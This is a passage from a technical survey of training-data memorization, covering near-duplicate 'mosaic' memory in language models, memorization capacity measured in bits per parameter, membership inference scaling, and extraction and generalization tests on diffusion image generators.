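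The memorization score is the model's loss on a sequence divided by a reference model's loss on the same sequence. It was computed for each original sequence (the members) and for 100 similar sequences that had not been inserted (the non-members). The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that this score correctly ranks a random member against a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Versions inserted | AUC | Longest run shared by any two versions |
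|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 | 100 tokens |
| Original and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 | 61 tokens |
| Original and nine with 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 | 42 tokens |
| Original and nine with 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 | 26 tokens |
| Original and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 | 14 tokens |
| The original only | 0.59 | None |

When the altered versions had four tokens replaced, the AUC was almost as high as with exact copies. It would have stayed near 0.59 if the altered versions had contributed nothing. The difference of 0.03 between altered and exact copies is not much larger than the uncertainty of about 0.02 in each estimate. Shilov and colleagues call this memorization from altered versions mosaic memory, because the model pieces a sequence together from overlapping fragments of different versions.

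A search for exact 50-token matches would have found nothing to remove in the typical set with eight replacements. When the researchers spaced the replacements evenly, four were enough. The longest shared run fell to about 41 tokens, while the AUC was 0.86. Comparing whole documents would not help much either, because a 100-token passage is a tiny part of a book.

AUC does not rise in proportion to the number of copies, so these figures don't show how much one altered copy is worth relative to an exact copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this for four models with between one and three billion parameters. They found how many exact copies produced the same AUC as a set of altered copies, then divided that number by the number of altered copies. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and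 one with half its tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. They found similar effects when they prompted models to reproduce the sequences approximately, so the result is not limited to membership inference.

Shared wording contributed much more to memorization of a particular text than shared meaning did. Altered copies contributed only slightly more when the replacement words fitted the context, and so kept more of the meaning, than when they were random. Paraphrases contributed mainly to the extent that they reused the same tokens. A training item in different words can still teach a model how to answer a test question.

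Altered copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues sampled 100-token sequences that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile, and found that almost 30% had at least one other version with four or fewer tokens changed. For 10% of the sequences, these versions outnumbered the exact copies. Altered copies are also common in SlimPajama, even though its developers had removed near-duplicate documents. On average, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies there had another 3,000 copies within ten edits.

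A study that relates memorization to the number of exact copies will attribute the effect of near-duplicates to those copies. Reports of memorization without duplication are also less certain, because the studies that *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* cites for that finding counted only exact matches. A phone number that they counted in one document may appear in several others with different punctuation.

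### Completing text after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed many thousands of memorized texts from the training data at once and trained again:

1. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted the model with the first 25, and kept the sequences whose other 25 it reproduced exactly under greedy decoding. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598.
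3. They removed these sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and gave it the same prompts.

The removal rules were based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The weakest rule deleted only exact copies of a listed 50-token sequence. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch of the data that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence.

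The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences after exact copies were removed, but about 1% after the five-token rule was applied. That rule deleted 31% of all the training data, whereas removing exact copies deleted 0.05%, so the model trained after the five-token rule may have completed fewer sequences partly because it had less text to learn from.

Many of the sequences that survived the exact-copy rule came from templates. One was a genealogy website's page about the Irish McSweeney family. Prompted with the text up to the surname, the model generated questions about where the family came from and what its crest was. The same site's page about the English Ragsdale family has the same questions. Other sequences were widely copied passages, such as a standard definition of dyslexia. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for near-duplicates of a few randomly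 chosen sequences and found some for every one. The sequences that survived the five-token rule were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A separate model trained on different data could complete a larger share of these, which supports the view that they are predictable without memorization.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-copy experiment with OLMo 2 1B and 1,000 memorized sequences. Many of the passages the model could complete before the removal were software licences and other boilerplate. Removing exact copies is a weak test for this kind of text, because deleting every copy of a copyright notice dated 2013 leaves the same notice with other dates in the training data.

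Liu and colleagues then showed that someone could exploit the weakness. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each for fine-tuning. In one experiment, they randomly replaced about half the tokens in each version. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original word for word, because tokens missing from one version were present in others. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also often worked. Splitting the text into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

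They conclude that n-gram overlap is a poor definition of membership, whatever the value of n. If n is low, a text can count as a member just because it shares common phrases with the training data. If n is high, the definition misses texts that the training data plainly contain in another form. They also warn developers that removing a text and retraining may not stop a model from producing it.

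### How close a copy has to be

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence that extraction is an unreliable sign of memorization. Liu and colleagues had not removed the near-duplicates, they argue, so the texts were still members and the models had memorized them. Cooper and colleagues define membership at a chosen tolerance ε. For a sequence s,

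membership(s) = 1 if the training data contain a sequence of the same length within distance ε of s, and 0 otherwise

The distance can be the number of token edits or another measure of difference. With ε = 0, only an exact copy counts.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. Liu and colleagues describe many of the completed sequences as members of the training data under a different definition. Both sides can be right, because extraction can be good evidence that a model memorized some version of a text even if n-gram overlap is a bad way to decide whether the text was there.

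The objection applies much better to the 40% than to the 1%. Breaking up every run of five tokens in a 50-token sequence takes at least ten edits, so no text that survived the five-token rule can be within five edits of a removed sequence. Cooper and colleagues used that five-edit tolerance in their work on near-verbatim extraction. At that tolerance, the sequences in the 1% were non-members, yet the models completed them. This does not undermine extraction as a method, because matched controls, such as other series of Roman numerals, would score just as high.

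For the 40%, the answer depends on the tolerance. Suppose that the closest texts left in the training data are the ones in this table:

| Removed text | Closest text left | ε = 0 | ε = 5 edits | ε = 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice dated 2013 | The same notice dated 2012 | Non-member | Member | Member |
| Page about the Irish McSweeney family | Page about the English Ragsdale family | Non-member | Non-member | Probably a member |

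The two family pages differ in the year, the nationality (which occurs twice) and the surname (three times), so they are at least six edits apart, and more if a surname takes several tokens. Nobody has counted how many of the sequences in the 40% have a copy within five edits, because Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of only a few.

A limit on the number of token edits does not always identify near-duplicates. Switching the case of random letters can change almost every token, so the altered text is many edits away from the original but identical to it if the comparison ignores case. In the experiment that replaced half the tokens, no single version was close to the original, but together the versions contained all of it. A definition that checks one training sequence at a time will miss this if its tolerance is strict. The mosaic memory results also suggest that a limit is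 hard to set, because an altered copy contributes gradually less to memorization as more tokens change, with no natural threshold.

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, each page must be labeled a member or non-member of the training data, although a completion can combine memorization and generalization. If a model completes the McSweeney page after training only on pages about other families, it has memorized the template's wording and copied the surname from the prompt. The whole completion is nevertheless attributed to memorization if the page counts as a member, and to generalization otherwise.

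## Counting memorized information in bits

Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits, which avoids this all-or-nothing choice. Their measure allows part of a model's information about a passage to come from general patterns and part from what it stored about that passage. They call the second part unintended memorization, meaning the information a model contains about a specific dataset beyond its information about the process that produced the data.

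### From probability to code length

The count relies on a link between prediction and compression that Claude Shannon formalized in 1948. If a sender and a receiver share a model that gives a text the probability p, a technique called arithmetic coding lets the sender transmit the text in about

−log₂ p bits

The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text. A text with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits to encode. This code length is the model's usual loss on the text, converted from nats to bits at about 1.44 bits per nat.

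Morris and colleagues start from an ideal measure, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. No method can compute that length in general, so they estimate it with the code lengths that actual models achieve:

unintended memorization = code length with a reference model − code length with the reference model and the trained model

The reference model represents the general patterns in the data. When both models are available, the sender uses whichever gives the shorter code, so the result for a text x can't be negative:

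m(x) = max(0, log₂ P(x | trained model) − log₂ P(x | reference model))

For example, a sentence might consist of the words "You can reach Maria on" followed by seven random digits. If the reference model uses 30 bits for the words and gives each digit a probability of 0.1, which adds 3.32 bits per digit, the whole sentence takes 53.3 bits. If the trained model uses 29 bits for the words and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the digits add only 1.1 bits. The trained model therefore uses 23.2 fewer bits, 22.2 of which come from the phone number.

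The memorization score for the answer to 2 to the power 100 depends heavily on the reference model. A reference model that can multiply, and gives the answer a probability of 0.9, needs 0.15 bits to encode it. The trained model then can't score more than 0.15 bits, whatever probability it gives the answer. A reference model that can't multiply needs about 103 bits to encode the 31 digits, and the measure would then count the trained model's skill at arithmetic as memorization.

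Adversarial compression also treats memorization as a way of shortening a text, but it counts prompt tokens and doesn't use a reference model. Another advantage of counting bits is that the results can be summed across items. Morris and colleagues prove that the bits memorized from independent items sum to no more than the total memorized from the dataset, and that this total can't exceed the information in the trained model. A model with 16-bit parameters therefore can't memorize more than 16 bits per parameter.

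### Filling a model with random tokens

To measure how much information a model can store in practice, Morris and colleagues trained models on data with no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Other sequences don't help predict a given sequence, so its reference code length is exactly 704 bits, and a model can encode it in fewer bits only by storing information about that sequence.

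The researchers trained GPT-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, with 2,048 sequences per step. The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total number of memorized bits levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity grew by 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold the equivalent of about 5,100 complete sequences.

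The estimate predicted the number of memorized bits with an average error below 2% when sequence length varied from 4 to 256 tokens or vocabulary size from 128 to 4,096. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average memorization only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used hardly any of the extra 16 bits for memorization.

The plateau is a lower bound on capacity, because a model might store more with longer training. In one series, most dataset sizes gave about 3.6 million memorized bits, but 8 million sequences gave only 1.98 million. A million training steps cover each of 8 million sequences about 256 times, but each of 16,000 sequences 128,000 times. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the effect of training time directly. They pretrained a 2.2-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then trained all its weights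 on random sequences. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. They measured less than 0.25 bits per sequence on random sequences the model had not seen, so false positives were negligible.

### Why other estimates are nearer two bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead of tokens. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people, with random attributes such as birth date, university and employer, and described them in varied English sentences. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must hold about those facts. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times during training and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits left the capacity unchanged, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

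This is a different quantity from the 3.6 bits. The biographies change their wording from one exposure to the next, and the count covers only the facts, not what the model stores about English or the sentence templates. The model can also give these facts in answer to questions. Real training data may further reduce the capacity for a given kind of fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of low-value text for every useful token, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

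Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies tuned and trained their models too little. They used random facts of three tokens each (a subject, a relation and an object), showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that got every fact right. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If capacity really grew that fast with width, a fixed number of bits per parameter would not describe it.

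But that result leaves out the parameters in the embedding table, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Each new subject in these experiments added a row, and with 49,920 facts, the table contained 99% of the parameters. The facts amounted to about 700,000 bits, and the 4,617 parameters outside the table could hold at most 148,000 bits at 32 bits each, so most of the information must have been in the table. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, so their data fit a fixed rate quite well.

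*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure for small models that had to memorize random answers to short inputs.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Random facts in English biographies | 2 (1,000 exposures), 1 (100 exposures) |
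| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-token facts, largest datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short inputs | 0.785 |

Even within one model, some parameters can store more than others. Tan and colleagues froze their small model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 2.03 bits per parameter when attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 3.06 when attached to the layers that process each position separately. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore describes small GPT-style models after very long training on random tokens, and other models or data may give a different rate.

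### What the estimate implies for a large model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest model in the capacity experiment had 20 million parameters, 1/400 as many, and was trained on each example far more times than a large model is trained on most of its corpus.

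Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three, the model can't have memorized more than a small part of its corpus. If a reference model needs 3 bits per token for ordinary text, the whole corpus contains 45 trillion bits, and the model has room for about 0.06% of it. But 0.002 bits per token is only an average, and 0.06% of the corpus is still a lot of text. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes 300,000 bits at that rate, so the model would have room for about 96,000 such novels if it stored nothing else.

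### Web text past the point of full capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, which they cut into 64-token sequences. FineWeb's developers had already removed duplicates, but 1 to 2% of the shortened sequences were still identical to others, so the researchers removed duplicates again. The reference model was either a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset or whichever model compressed the text best, which could be much larger.

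Total unintended memorization grew as the researchers added text to small datasets, peaked around the model's capacity, and then fell. Their explanation is that a full model replaces information about single sequences with general knowledge that helps with many of them.

Loss on unseen text followed a related pattern, known as double descent. More data or a larger model usually lowers this loss, but in double descent it falls, rises for a while and then falls again. Morris and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the amount of data, measuring both the dataset and the model's capacity in bits. Loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They theorize that a model can store sequences one by one while it has room, but a full model can improve only by storing what sequences have in common.

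In 2025 Morris and colleagues called this turning point the start of "grokking". The word usually refers to a delay within a single training run, when a model gets its training examples right early but becomes accurate on unseen examples only much later. But Morris and colleagues were comparing separate models trained on datasets of different sizes. The abstract of the 2026 ICML version, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same capacity and the same fall in memorization but no longer contains the word.

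Song and Ye studied grokking in the usual sense, and their results suggest that limited capacity is not the only thing that makes models generalize. They trained small models on half of all the division problems modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, and by their capacity estimate a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize them. Yet models with well above the required capacity still learned to divide without first memorizing the answers. The delay between memorizing and generalizing became consistent only in larger models, at roughly the size where memorizing an equal amount of random data was faster than learning division. This shows that a model with room to memorize its data may learn the pattern first because that is faster. It doesn't refute the account of double descent, since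 web text is much less regular than division.

Morris and colleagues also tested extraction, using the first 32 tokens of each sequence as the prompt. When the training set was very small, the models completed every sequence. The extraction rate fell as the dataset grew, but it levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 unseen sequences. They concluded that generalization accounts for all successful extraction when a deduplicated dataset is large enough. Under Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison, such predictable completions would not count as memorized.

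"All" is too strong for individual texts, because the two rates would look the same even if a model had memorized one sequence in 100,000. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on 65,536 sequences of mostly English text, and it clearly memorized some of them. It could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token, and 17 of the 20 most memorized sequences contained text in languages other than English. Real text varies in how hard it is to predict, and models memorize it much less evenly than random sequences, which are all equally hard to predict.

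### Choosing the reference model

Both reference models can make memorization of real text look smaller than it is. The whole dataset includes the tested sequences, so the reference model trained on it may have memorized some of the same striking passages as the model being tested. The subtraction then removes those bits from the count. This should matter little for a typical sequence, since one model can't store much about each item in a very large dataset, but it matters for the passages that models memorize most readily.

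A much larger reference model causes a different problem. Suppose a small model needs 260 bits for a sequence if it has not trained on it and 230 if it has, while the large reference needs 210. Training on the sequence saved 30 bits, and comparing models trained with and without it would show this. But the measured unintended memorization is zero, because the small model still needs more bits than the reference. This effect may explain part of the measured fall in memorization on large datasets, since the trained models there did worse on average than the best reference. Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorization as a case of their measure in which the reference is another model of the same family.

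Researchers can avoid the choice by planting randomly generated secrets, as Tan and colleagues did. A two-digit secret contains 6.6 bits and an eight-digit secret 26.6, whatever the model knows about language. An adapter trained to imitate answers containing the secrets stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% in the eight-digit ones. Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from rewards for its own attempts. It stored none of the secrets, because it rarely or never guessed one and so received no reward for it. Planting secrets gives an exact count for the planted digits, but not for the ordinary text around them.

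### Predicting when membership inference fails

If a model holds fewer bits about each text as its dataset grows, the texts it trained on should become harder to identify. Morris and colleagues tested this with the simplest form of membership inference, which labels a text as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members that the test flags. A score of 1 is perfect, and they treat 0.5 as equivalent to guessing.

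Membership inference succeeded more often than extraction in every comparison. In some cases it had an F1 score of 0.97 even though the researchers could not extract any sequences.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores:

F1 = ½ × (1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (r + c₃)))

Here r is the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and the three constants come from the data. Since c₂ is negative, the score falls towards 0.5 as the dataset grows. The published formula inverts this ratio, but with the published constants that would make membership inference easier on larger datasets, which contradicts the paper's results.

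To test the law, the researchers calculated how much data should produce a given score in two larger models, then trained the models on that amount.

| Model size | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |
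| 124 million parameters | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million parameters | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million parameters | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The law's predictions were good at both ends of the curve. In the middle, where a small change in the amount of data makes a large difference, they were off by 4 points for the larger model and 9 for the smaller. With 64-token sequences, the score fell to 0.55 at about seven training tokens per parameter. Today's language models train on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, and the law predicts a score of 0.5 for them.

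### Stronger tests still find a signal

That prediction applies only to tests that use nothing but the loss. Such a test confuses a memorized text with one that is easy to predict. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of their study of GPT-2-style models, used a stronger method called the likelihood ratio attack:

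1. Collect a text's losses in reference models trained with it and in reference models trained without it.
2. Fit a probability distribution to each group of losses.
3. Measure the text's loss in the target model, and divide its probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second.
4. Label the text a member if the ratio is above a threshold.

With 128 reference models, they attacked models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters that had trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the law of Morris and colleagues predicts that attacks will do little better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, where 0.5 is guessing, so these models retained weak but usable information about their training texts. The 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUC and the 489-million-parameter model had the lowest, with no steady trend by size.

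Some of their results are consistent with the idea that what matters is capacity relative to data. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack worked better on larger models. But smaller datasets did not always make the attack easier. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was lower with far fewer. This is probably because a single pass over 50,000 texts is too little training to affect the model much, whereas Morris and colleagues trained their models for much longer.

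An attack can also have a good average score but be unreliable on individual texts. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same texts, changing only the random seed that sets their order. The attack's AUC was stable at about 0.75. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of non-members, its decisions on 18.4% of the members were split so evenly across the copies that they looked like coin flips. If the attack correctly flags one of these texts in a single model, that is largely luck.

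OLMo 2 1B is a harder case, because its developers trained it on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. Banaei and colleagues found that tests without a reference model had an AUC within 0.07 of guessing, roughly as the scaling law predicts. Comparing the model with the developers' original, which had not seen the inserted documents, raised the AUC to 0.767. Averaging the scores of 20 documents at a time gave an AUC of 0.990. With 13 pairs of inserted and held-back documents, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the usual 5% significance level. A publisher with many articles can therefore detect training much more reliably than a writer with one, provided that comparable unseen articles and a close reference model are available.

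The size of the effect gives a rough check on the estimate that a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits. That capacity averages 0.0009 bits for each of 4 trillion training tokens. One exposure made an inserted document about 0.032 bits per token easier to predict, which is more than 30 times that average. The two figures are compatible if the model had mostly overwritten what it learned earlier. If all 50 billion tokens of the final training stage left an equally strong trace, they would take up 1.6 billion bits, less than half of the estimated capacity. This total is only approximate because the effects of related documents may overlap.

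### Room for whole books

Llama 3.1 70B's near-complete copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is compatible with the finding by Morris and colleagues that extraction falls to the rate for unseen text. They used much smaller models and removed all duplicates, while popular books appear on the web in many copies and quotations. Their sequences were only 64 tokens long, so their results don't show how a model stores a long work whose passages overlap with one another and with other pages.

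A model with 70 billion parameters also has enough capacity to memorize a novel. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 252 billion bits, and a novel of 100,000 tokens at 3 bits per token would use about a millionth of that. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, the model's capacity is 0.017 bits per token. For a 50-token suffix to have a generation probability of 0.1%, the model must shorten its code for the suffix from 150 bits to 10, which means storing 2.8 bits per token, or about 170 times the average. A model can store this much about thousands of books and still hold almost nothing specific about most of its training text.

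## Memorization in image generators

Image generators can also copy their training data, and some of the tests on them separate memorization from generalization more directly than most tests on text. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe as nothing more than image denoisers. In training, a program mixes an image x with random noise ε, and the network learns to predict the noise:

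noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

loss = squared distance between ε and the network's prediction

The image is almost intact when *a* is close to 1, and only noise remains when *a* is 0. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise a little at a time. Text-to-image models also take a caption or prompt as input.

A classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new images, but a diffusion model can't. Marion and Wu (2026) explain in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a network with the lowest possible training loss would generate only near-exact copies of its training images. Its estimate of the image under the noise would be an average of the training images, weighted towards those closest to the noisy picture. As the noise shrinks, one image gets nearly all the weight.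 A diffusion model therefore produces new pictures only because it never reaches the lowest possible loss.

### Finding the nearest training image

To detect copies, researchers compare each generated picture with the training images. Pixels almost never match exactly, so they need a measure of distance and a threshold. Nasr and colleagues used

distance = √(sum of squared pixel differences / number of pixel values)

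This runs from 0 to 1. Compressing a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

A fixed threshold fails on simple pictures. On CIFAR-10, even a strict threshold of 0.05 mostly flagged blue skies and green landscapes, because any new picture of a clear sky is close to every other one. One such picture was 0.06 from its nearest training image but about as close to many others. A real copy was slightly further from its nearest training image, at 0.07, but more than 0.2 from almost all the rest. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided by the distance to other similar images:

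adjusted distance = distance to the nearest image / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

If the 50 nearest training images are 0.07 away on average for the sky and 0.2 for the copy, the adjusted distances are 1.7 and 0.7, so the copy correctly ranks as the closer match. The other training images work like matched controls, showing how close a match to expect without copying.

Many later studies use a simpler rule and count a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule misses copies of images that appear more than once in the training set, because such a copy is almost equally far from its two nearest training images.

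Distances computed over a whole image can also miss partial copies. Webster (2023) found in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that models sometimes copy most of a training image but change part of it. To recognize these "template" copies, a researcher has to find the original and mask out the part that varies.

### Extraction from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues tested an early version of Stable Diffusion, an open model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images:

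1. They looked for near-duplicates in the training data and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total.
3. They looked for captions that gave at least ten nearly identical pictures. Different starting noise should give different pictures unless the model has memorized one.
4. They compared the most suspicious pictures with the training images.

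A search of the model's outputs found 94 training images reproduced to within a distance of 0.15, and 109 when matches were judged by eye. That is about three for every 10,000 captions, even though the captions were chosen to favor memorization. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

The same procedure extracted 23 images from Imagen, a two-billion-parameter Google model, using only 1,000 captions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 1,000 captions came from a narrower selection of the most duplicated images. A test on unusual images is better evidence that Imagen memorized more, because Nasr and colleagues extracted three of the 500 most unusual from Imagen and none of the 10,000 most unusual from Stable Diffusion.

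These results are for models from 2022. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that exact copying is much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. But deduplication doesn't eliminate copying. When Nasr and colleagues removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained a small model, the number of training images reproduced in about a million samples fell only from 1,280 to 986. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had deduplicated its data, and from Midjourney v4.

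Extraction finds a few copies among millions of generated images but doesn't show how the model made the rest. An image blended from several training images could be far from each of them, and comparing it with the nearest one would wrongly classify it as new.

### Two models, separate data and the same noise

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, found a way to test for generalization without relying on the nearest image. They used photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels:

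1. They removed near-duplicates from the collection.
2. They drew two sets of N photographs with none in common.
3. They trained one network on each set.
4. They started both networks from the same noise and compared the two resulting pictures with each other and with the training photographs.

| Photographs in each set | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Two different faces, each nearly identical to a photograph in that network's own set |
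| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training photograph, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face, unlike the photographs in either set |

The last row is direct evidence of generalization. The two networks were trained on separate sets of photographs, so if each had blended a few of its own, they would have had to make the same face from different photographs. The shared result must come from patterns common to both sets and from how the networks are built and trained. This agreement is stronger evidence of generalization than a small gap between average training and test error.

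The test also worked with photographs of bedrooms. With 100 photographs in each training set, the networks produced patchworks of their training images, which shows that a model can depend heavily on its data without copying any one image.

Two networks can agree and still be wrong, as they would if both always produced the same grey square. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore judged accuracy separately, by the quality of the pictures and by tests on artificial images for which they knew how well the best possible denoiser performs. Removing near-duplicates first is also essential, because if both training sets contain the same photograph, both networks can memorize it and agree without generalizing.

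Even with 100,000 photographs, the two networks produced different faces from some starting noise. A model can also generalize on most of its data and memorize the rest. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes a model trained on CIFAR-10 with some images duplicated. The model tended to memorize the duplicated images and generalize on the others. This would explain how Stable Diffusion could reproduce a photograph that had a hundred near-duplicates in its training data and still make new pictures from most prompts.

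The test is hard to run on commercial models because it requires training two models from scratch on separate data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training a single large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. Outsiders usually don't have the training images, so they can't split them or remove near-duplicates, and many services don't let users set the starting noise. Even a developer who ran the test would be measuring two new models, each trained on half the data, rather than the model already on sale.

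Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, turned the idea into a measurement of how much a generated picture reveals about which model produced it. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they trained four models on separately drawn sets of ImageNet photographs. If the models memorize, a picture identifies the model and its training set, but if they generalize, any of the four could have made it. Larger models needed more photographs before they stopped copying. Using a formula fitted to smaller models, the researchers predicted the measurement for a larger model trained on 250,000 photographs to within 7%, and correctly predicted that it would make no copies.

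Just past the point where copying stopped, the models produced new but blurred images, which became sharper only with more training data. The largest model had 83 million parameters, and Pai and colleagues leave leading commercial models to future work.

### The interval before memorization begins

Whether a model copies also depends on how long it trains. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a network with four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. They regularly generated 10,000 pictures and counted the copies. The network began to make good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. It began to make copies much later, at a time proportional to the number of photographs n:

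start of memorization ≈ 300 × n steps

With 1,000 photographs, the network starts copying at about 300,000 steps, after an interval of 200,000 steps in which it makes good new pictures. With 10,000 photographs, that interval is 2.9 million steps. With fewer than about 330, the formula implies that copying starts before the pictures are good.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on every photograph at every step, so that after a given number of steps a network had seen each one equally often in a small or a large dataset. Memorization still started later with more photographs, so the delay is not only due to each photograph coming up less often in a larger dataset. In their explanation, the patterns common to all faces form a smooth function, which networks learn quickly, while memorization requires sharp local changes around each photograph, which take much longer to learn.

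The figure of 300 steps per photograph applies only to this experiment, but other researchers have also found that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of training images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found this with half-billion-parameter models trained on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Marion and Wu found it too, and showed that larger models start to memorize sooner.

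Favero and colleagues also repeated the split-data test at successive points in training, with 2,048 faces in each set. The two models made nearly identical pictures until memorization began, after which each model's pictures became more like its own training photographs. The amount of data needed to pass the test therefore depends on when training stops.

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that commercial models rarely copy because their datasets are so large that training ends long before memorization would begin. This explanation is plausible for typical images, but the experiments behind it used at most tens of thousands of images, and the extraction results show that some heavily duplicated images are memorized anyway. The usual measures of image quality would not reveal this memorization. When Marion and Wu used them to compare generated images with the training set and with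 a test set, the two distances stayed almost equal even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies.

### Simple data and overfitting

A model may produce nearly the same pixels every time without having memorized them. If a prompt asks for a black background, every picture will have one. But if a prompt for a product always gives the same room with the same furniture, the model has probably memorized a catalog photograph. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, developed a method to tell these cases apart.

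They measure how tightly the model constrains each pixel by the curvature of the log-probability, meaning how sharply the probability falls when the pixel changes. For a pixel that follows a bell curve independently of the others,

curvature = 1 / variance

A pixel with a variance of 0.01 has a curvature of 100, whether the cause is a black background or a memorized photograph. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature from a baseline that has fitted the data less closely:

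curvature difference = curvature with the prompt − curvature from the baseline

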